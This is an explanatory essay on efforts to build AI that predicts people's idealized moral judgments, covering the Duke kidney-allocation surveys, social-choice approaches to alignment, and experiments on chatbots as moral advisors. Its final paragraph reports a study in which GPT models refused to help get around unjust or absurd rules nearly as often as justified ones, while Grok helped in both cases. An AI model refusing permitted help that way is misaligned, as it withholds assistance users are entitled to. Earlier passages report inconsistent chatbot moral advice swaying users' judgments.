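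Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take the idea of correcting for ignorance from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that most Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it, and that they would reject it if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say a 1976 study confirmed this. They suggest giving different amounts of information to different participants and measuring how their judgments change. If someone changes her mind after learning a fact she considers relevant, her new judgment fits her values better.

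Researchers could try to detect confusion by varying how many features participants have to consider at once. Suppose someone puts great weight on age when she compares patients on nine features but not when she compares them on three. She may have been overwhelmed by the nine features and focused on age because it was simple. But age may really matter more to her when she also considers some of the other features, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it could be hard to tell which explanation is right.

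To reduce bias, researchers would leave out features that most people think should not affect the decision, such as race, religion and wealth. Postcodes and other details can still indicate race or wealth, so researchers would also check whether Black and white patients with otherwise similar features were equally likely to get a kidney, and adjust the AI if they were not.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all these methods when they wrote. The correction for ignorance is the most convincing because researchers can check its predictions by informing people and asking them again, whereas they can't remove people's prejudices to check a correction for bias.

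Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the general method "artificial improved democracy" and compare its advice to satellite navigation, which drivers often rightly trust over their own instincts. But unlike a driver, who finds out whether he has reached his destination, a surgeon using such a system may never find out whether he chose the right patient. The comparison also does little to answer the worry that people who rely on a machine will lose their own moral skills. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this danger "overblown" but offer no evidence.

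### The book and its reviewers

Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer presented the method to a wider audience in their 2024 book, *Moral AI: And How We Get There*. They argue that people can build and use AI safely and ethically if they deal with its moral problems deliberately. Most of the book is about safety, privacy, fairness and responsibility, and about what companies and governments should do. The sixth of its seven chapters is about whether AI can incorporate human morality, with kidney allocation as the main example.

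Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, strongly recommends the book as accessible and thorough. In *Sztuczna Inteligencja*, a review in a Polish journal of theology and morality, Szczęch (2025) finds most of the book superficial and complains that its most original idea gets only about 15 pages. He argues that the wording and order of survey questions affect the answers, and that how researchers explain the facts will too. He also thinks that preferring idealized judgments assumes there is one true ethics.

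The last objection is the weakest, because someone can prefer her informed judgment for fitting her own values even if no single ethics is true. The objection about wording is harder to answer. A researcher who tells participants that heavy drinking can damage the kidneys may get different answers from one who tells them that alcoholism is a disease. Both statements are true, so "informed" judgment may depend on which facts people hear first and how much attention each gets.

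OpenAI has also funded research at Duke University. The record for Duke's *Making Moral AI* grant lists its dates as July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2026, although press reports gave an end date of 2025.

### Idealized judgment as an alignment target

A surgeon can ignore a prediction, but an AI system would have to follow one that served as its alignment target, which would give the prediction much more power. In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues suggested that an AI could use the values of one person or group, let models of many people vote, or use only the values that everyone shares.

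Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers who want an AI to follow society's views still have to make ethical decisions themselves. They must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A vote can't settle whose views count, because someone must first decide who votes. Children and future generations may have a lot at stake but no say. Measuring views is also difficult. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learned from her driving would speed, but one that asked her how people should drive might not.

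In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) recommend using social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' views into one decision. Designers could select a representative sample of people with the methods used for citizens' assemblies, or let the people affected elect representatives. Either approach is much better than relying on whoever signs up for an online survey, but designers would still have to decide who counts as affected.

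Even with a perfectly representative sample, majorities could override minorities. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, used 18 million choices by 1.3 million people about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then averaged the weights. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that this averaging gives minorities less than their share of influence.

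Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group agrees. Each group's weights form an arrow, and the angle between the arrows widens as the groups disagree more. If the minority makes up 30% of the population and the arrows are at right angles, the minority gets its way in about 26% of disputed cases. At 150 degrees this falls to about 13%, so the minority loses influence as the disagreement grows. The groups can also exaggerate their views. In any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing what it reports, the majority wins every dispute.

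Freedman and colleagues' ranking has a similar effect, although these results don't apply directly to their study because they did not average weights in this way. The model predicts that about 66% of people would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks over a 30-year-old heavy drinker whose cancer is in remission. If a tie came down to these two, the algorithm would choose the older patient every time, even though a predicted 34% of people would choose the younger one.

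One remedy is to follow a randomly chosen person's views in each case. Minorities would then get a proportionate share of influence, and nobody would gain by exaggerating their views, but Feffer and colleagues note that economists have criticized this method for leaving too much to chance. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies other ways to share influence over a series of decisions. Any such method could treat two kidney patients with the same needs and history differently because different voters' views decided their cases. That would be fair to the voters but perhaps not to the patients.

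Correcting for bias might protect minorities, but someone has to decide what counts as bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg largely treat a factor as a bias if most people reject it. This works for race, which hardly any of their participants wanted to consider, but it would miss a prejudice that most people share. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that if most people who rate AI outputs don't notice some form of discrimination, an AI trained on their ratings will almost certainly cause harm.

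Choices alone may not reveal whether someone is biased. A person who always ranks heavy drinkers lower might despise them, or she might believe that people should bear the consequences of their own decisions. Asking for her reasons would help, but she might sincerely defend a prejudice. Conitzer and colleagues ask in their 2024 paper, without answering, whether people's "true" values correspond to anything real and whether someone could use corrections for bias to remove inconvenient opinions. One safeguard would be to publish every correction and the uncorrected result, so that people could see whose views had changed the outcome and whose had been removed.

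Agreement after correction would not prove a judgment right. Baum points out that claiming crowds make better moral decisions requires a standard of "better". If that standard is the crowd's own view, the argument is circular, and if it comes from somewhere else, designers have already chosen an ethical view. He also doubts that reflection always improves people's views. For example, the philosopher David Benatar concluded after reflection that having children is wrong, and humanity would end if everyone accepted this.

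This example is less of a problem for the Duke group than for proposals to have an AI work out what people would think after unlimited reflection. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct only certain errors, and they treat the result as fallible evidence of what is right. Their position is reasonable for an AI that gives advice, but it gives less support for one that has to act on the result, because people affected by a mistake may have no chance to object.

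The voting rule can also decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank options A, B and C. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. If each option gets two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. If the option with the fewest first places, C, drops out and its votes go to those voters' second choices, A wins. A third method, which compares the options in pairs, picks B. Social choice theorists can explain how easily people could manipulate each rule, or whether adding a near-copy of one option would change the winner. They can't show that one rule is best for every purpose, so people still have to choose which rule to use.

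Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would drop aggregate preferences as the target for AI. They doubt that anyone can turn the ideal observer into a workable specification, and they propose that each AI follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. Those people could give some groups a veto or extra weight instead of counting everyone equally. This approach would suit a kidney exchange, which has a narrow purpose and a fairly clear set of stakeholders. The stakeholders would still have to settle who takes part in the negotiation and how much say each has. Patients with blood type O would have a strong claim to take part, since a low ranking could harm them the most.

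## Experiments on moral preferences and on moral advice from AI

Setting the rules of a kidney exchange requires finding out what people think is right, whether stakeholders negotiate the rules or a program learns them from survey answers. This is harder if people answer differently on different days, or if they decide in ways that a simple model can't represent. An AI that gives moral advice also has to improve people's decisions rather than just change them. Researchers have run experiments on both problems.

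### Asking the same people again

The original kidney-exchange study surveyed each participant once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, surveyed the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices between two imaginary patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order shuffled to make them harder to recognize. The researchers intended three of these pairs to be easy and three to be hard. They ran two studies with different patient features. They analyzed only people who answered at least half the questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits in one study and 52 of 82 in the other.

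In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for the easy pairs, but only 86–88% of the time for the hard pairs. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time.

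Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on this measure, because it counts whichever answer came up more often. So most people's answers were far from random, but only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer, on average, when they departed from their usual answer. The best explanation was that some choices were close. To measure closeness, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each feature a fixed weight:

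log [P(A) / P(B)] = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, such as years of life gained, and w₁ is its weight. Suppose Ines gives a weight of 0.1 to each year of life and 0.5 to each dependent. If patient A would gain five more years and patient B has one more dependent, the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the model predicts that Ines will choose each patient half the time. If A would instead gain 20 more years, the sum is 1.5, and the model predicts that she will choose A about 82% of the time. As the model predicts, participants wavered more when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal.

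This kind of wavering is therefore consistent with fixed weights, since the model predicts it, but it makes the weights harder to estimate. Close cases give the most information about how someone trades one feature against another, but a single answer is also least reliable in those cases.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more often than models of two different people, which agreed about 74% of the time. When the researchers did the same for an imaginary chooser who followed fixed rules perfectly, the models agreed only 88–89% of the time, so more than half of the disagreement within a person could come from the modeling. The researchers attribute the rest to people changing how they decide from one session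 to the next. It could also come from people who weigh considerations the same way each time but answer close calls at random, which the imaginary chooser never did.

The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had no stake in the outcome. Even so, the practical advice is sensible: a policy on who gets a kidney shouldn't rest on answers to hard questions that people were asked only once.

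### How people say they decide

Repeated surveys can show that someone changed her answer but not why. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 American adults, who talked through three choices about which patient should get a kidney, including two that had made people waver in the earlier study. Many said that weighing the patients' features came closest to what they did, although they could only rank the weights, not put numbers on them. A few gave each patient points and added them up.

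Other answers don't fit fixed weights. Half the participants used thresholds or something similar. One cared whether a patient had any dependents but not whether there were one or two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations." In Ines's model, a second dependent must count as much as the first. Some participants ignored waiting time until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two thought that children should count only if they, or the patient, were young, so the weight on dependents would vary with age. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

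Researchers could fix a model for any one of these people by replacing the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature, or by adding a term that combines dependents with age. But different people need different fixes, and a person's choices may not reveal which one they need. Keswani and colleagues therefore want individual models that can represent such rules. They warn that writing a rule for every situation would take too many rules, and that more flexible models, such as neural networks, may predict people's choices without deciding as people do. One participant expressed this worry about AI, saying, "They don't have my thought process."

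Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds while talking. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then started to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A survey would record this as instability, just like a change caused by a passing mood. The Duke program aims to predict what people would judge on reflection, so it should average out the effects of mood but keep the new judgment. To tell them apart, it would have to ask people for their reasons. Reasons are also imperfect evidence, since people may think of them after choosing. And 20 interviews can't show how common each way of deciding is.

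### Language models and the same kidney choices

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they might seem to offer a quick way to find out what people think. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave kidney choices from earlier studies to models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may answer differently.

One test used the eight patients from the original kidney-exchange study. The models agreed with people about the top two and the bottom two patients, but many gave more weight to drinking than to age, whereas people did the reverse. People usually chose the younger patient, but drinking and health together could outweigh age. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time, in effect giving age too much weight for the other two factors to outweigh it. Fixed weights can represent both patterns,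 but weights taken from these models would misrepresent people's preferences.

In another set of 14 choices, people went against the majority 17% of the time and the models between 0.2% and 6%. This difference is less striking than it looks, because asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that anyone using such a system would consult one model repeatedly, so its advice would not reflect the range of human opinion. That is a good reason not to treat a model as a sample of the public, but it doesn't show that models are more decided than individual people.

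The test of indecision is better evidence. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in many kinds of cases, and the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. A model with fixed weights can predict that Ines will split her choices evenly, but not whether she is torn, indifferent or missing a fact she needs. Offering people a way to abstain would at least identify the cases in which they don't want to choose.

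Further training made the models' predictions more accurate. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more choices from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, but a simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%, so what the language model had learned from human writing gave it no advantage. The trained models also began to flip coins, but at the wrong times, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people had done so.

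The training pooled everyone's answers, so a model had no information about whose choice it was predicting. When Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model for each person, accuracy was about 90%. Their study used different choices, so the accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, but the results support the case for individual models.

Language models can also rank acts much as people do but misjudge how good or bad people think they are. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), researchers compared two older ChatGPT models' predictions with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions and ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 cases. The models tended to rate good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. This would matter little for breaking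 ties in a kidney exchange, where only the ranking counts, but more for an advisor that has to weigh a small lie against a large benefit.

### Chatbots as moral advisors

The AMA would ask users for their moral criteria before advising them, but general-purpose chatbots give moral advice without this step. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, describe language models as artificial moral advisors already in use, for example when a healthcare chatbot helps someone decide on treatment. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) puts ChatGPT's traffic at about a billion messages a day and warns that any moral leaning it has could affect the morality of a whole society. A user can tell a chatbot that she is a Catholic or a utilitarian. If she only asks whether to report a colleague, though, the answer will reflect values from the chatbot's training, and she may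 not know what they are.

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, as they report in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023). They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and asked either whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person or whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop it.

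The advice shifted participants toward whichever verdict it recommended, and in the bridge case it changed which verdict the majority gave. It had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human moral advisor. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without it. If one of the two verdicts is correct, the advice recommending the other must have made some participants' judgments worse.

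Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the 767 people who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. People who ignored the advice were presumably more likely to forget it, so the average effect across all participants may have been smaller. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and again found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did. But it didn't affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were especially hard to change.

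Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others, like those over the last slice of pizza, rather than rare dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. They wanted to know whether people change their minds because they defer to the advisor or because they find its reasons convincing. If people defer, advisors they trust more should persuade them more, and advice should work equally well with or without reasons.

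In a study by Landes and colleagues, participants trusted human advisors more than AI, but both persuaded them equally. In a second study, participants talked to a real language model set up to give either sensible or useless advice at first. Its later advice was equally persuasive in both cases. In a third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, although absurd reasons seemed to make advice less persuasive. The researchers conclude that people judge each answer separately and defer to it if it seems good enough.

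This may overstate how much people defer. People already know the reasons for offering a partner the last slice, so a bare recommendation might be enough to remind them. A harder dilemma, with considerations few people would think of, would be a better test. Still, the third study gives reason to doubt that an advisor could protect its users' judgment just by explaining its advice, since people may read the explanation without relying on it.

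### Distrust, resistance and over-reliance

Advice can influence people who say they distrust its source. Across four studies with 2,604 participants, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found that people trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones. Participants also distrusted both human and AI advisors who gave utilitarian advice, such as sacrificing one person to save several, and they expected AI to give such advice. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human. This expectation could reduce trust in Savulescu and Maslen's advisor, because a machine that adds up scores may look utilitarian even when its user's values are not.

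These studies measured what people thought of advisors, not whether they followed advice in their own lives. Trust also seems to depend on how a chatbot talks. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people generally found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. In serious cases, they saw more moral agency in a competent chatbot, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. Myers and Everett report in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that people infer moral competence and even good motives from a machine's intelligence. If so, people may rely more on AI for moral advice as it gets better at mathematics or programming, even if its advice does not improve.

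Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, had predicted both resistance to AI moral advice and over-reliance on it. They argue that people don't have one stable set of values to enter into an artificial moral advisor (AMA), because people rebuild their preferences to suit the situation and are never free enough of bias to state their "true" values. Deciding whether to accept advice is also a moral judgment, so it is open to the same biases that the AMA is supposed to correct. People tend to accept claims that fit their politics and reject those that don't, so an AMA that learned from which advice its user accepted could end up telling her only what she already believed. Other users might stop judging for themselves and obey the AMA.

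The kidney studies support only a moderate version of the claim about values. People wavered over close calls, but they gave almost the same answers every time when the choice was clear. The trolley results also show that people don't reject all advice that goes against the usual view. But trolley problems have little to do with most people's politics. People may resist advice more when it touches on their identity or strong feelings, as Ikeda's results on negative emotions suggest. If so, the prejudices an advisor most needs to correct would also be the hardest for it to change.

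Liu and colleagues think a narrower artificial moral advisor for doctors would be more realistic, because medical ethics already has widely shared principles, but they expect it to face the same problems.

### Acceptable verdicts and good reasoning

People often rate AI moral advice highly when they read it. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The Ethicist*, an advice column in *The New York Times*. Scientific American reports that 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The comparison covered 50 dilemmas, and nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning,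 study finds*.

This shows that readers liked the advice, but they may have liked it because of how it was written. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them, and they rated GPT-4's higher. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply, attributes this to style and points out that undergraduates wrote the human answers. Appiah is a much stronger comparison, but a newspaper columnist also writes to interest readers, which may not be the best way to earn high ratings for trustworthiness.

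Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' moral competence. All but one tested verdicts. Three-quarters compared the verdicts with a supposedly correct answer, although reasonable people disagree about many of the cases. Only 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning, and only three papers tested whether a model knew when it needed more information. None checked whether the reasons a model gave were what had led it to its verdict. Nearly all the papers also described each case in a few sentences that picked out the morally relevant facts, but a person asking for advice may not know which facts are relevant.

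Snoswell and colleagues would rather assess whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within the range reasonable people accept, it has adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. They also want to know whether users can steer it towards their own moral views within those limits, which is the ability an AMA would need most. Only 13 of the 69 papers tested whether users could do this.

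Newer results are more favorable to the models. Seth Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) reports that, in a test with 1,000 written cases, leading models still picked out the morally relevant facts after his team added irrelevant details and unrelated conversations. The best models' analyses of moral dilemmas had scored only 60–70% on marking schemes that another group had asked philosophers to write, but nobody knew how well a human would have done. When Lazar's team asked models to write the marking schemes, the models scored as high as 89%, and their criteria were often clearer than the philosophers'. Lazar concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable."

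Reasoning consistently across cases is harder. Lazar's team wrote sets of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one before, and had models choose between each statement and a fixed alternative. A consistent model should choose saving a hundred people over the alternative at least as often as it chooses saving ten. The best models scored 70–80% for consistency, compared with 10% for a model that had only learned to predict text. Lazar thinks consistency matters because current models can easily produce a justification for either side of a question. A user who reads one good argument can't tell whether the model would follow the same principle next time.

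His team also tested how models respond when someone wants help getting around a rule that is unjust, absurd or illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT models refused almost as often as when refusing was justified, while xAI's Grok tended to help in both cases. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart. Two people with identical values could therefore get opposite advice about the same rule by asking different companies' chatbots.
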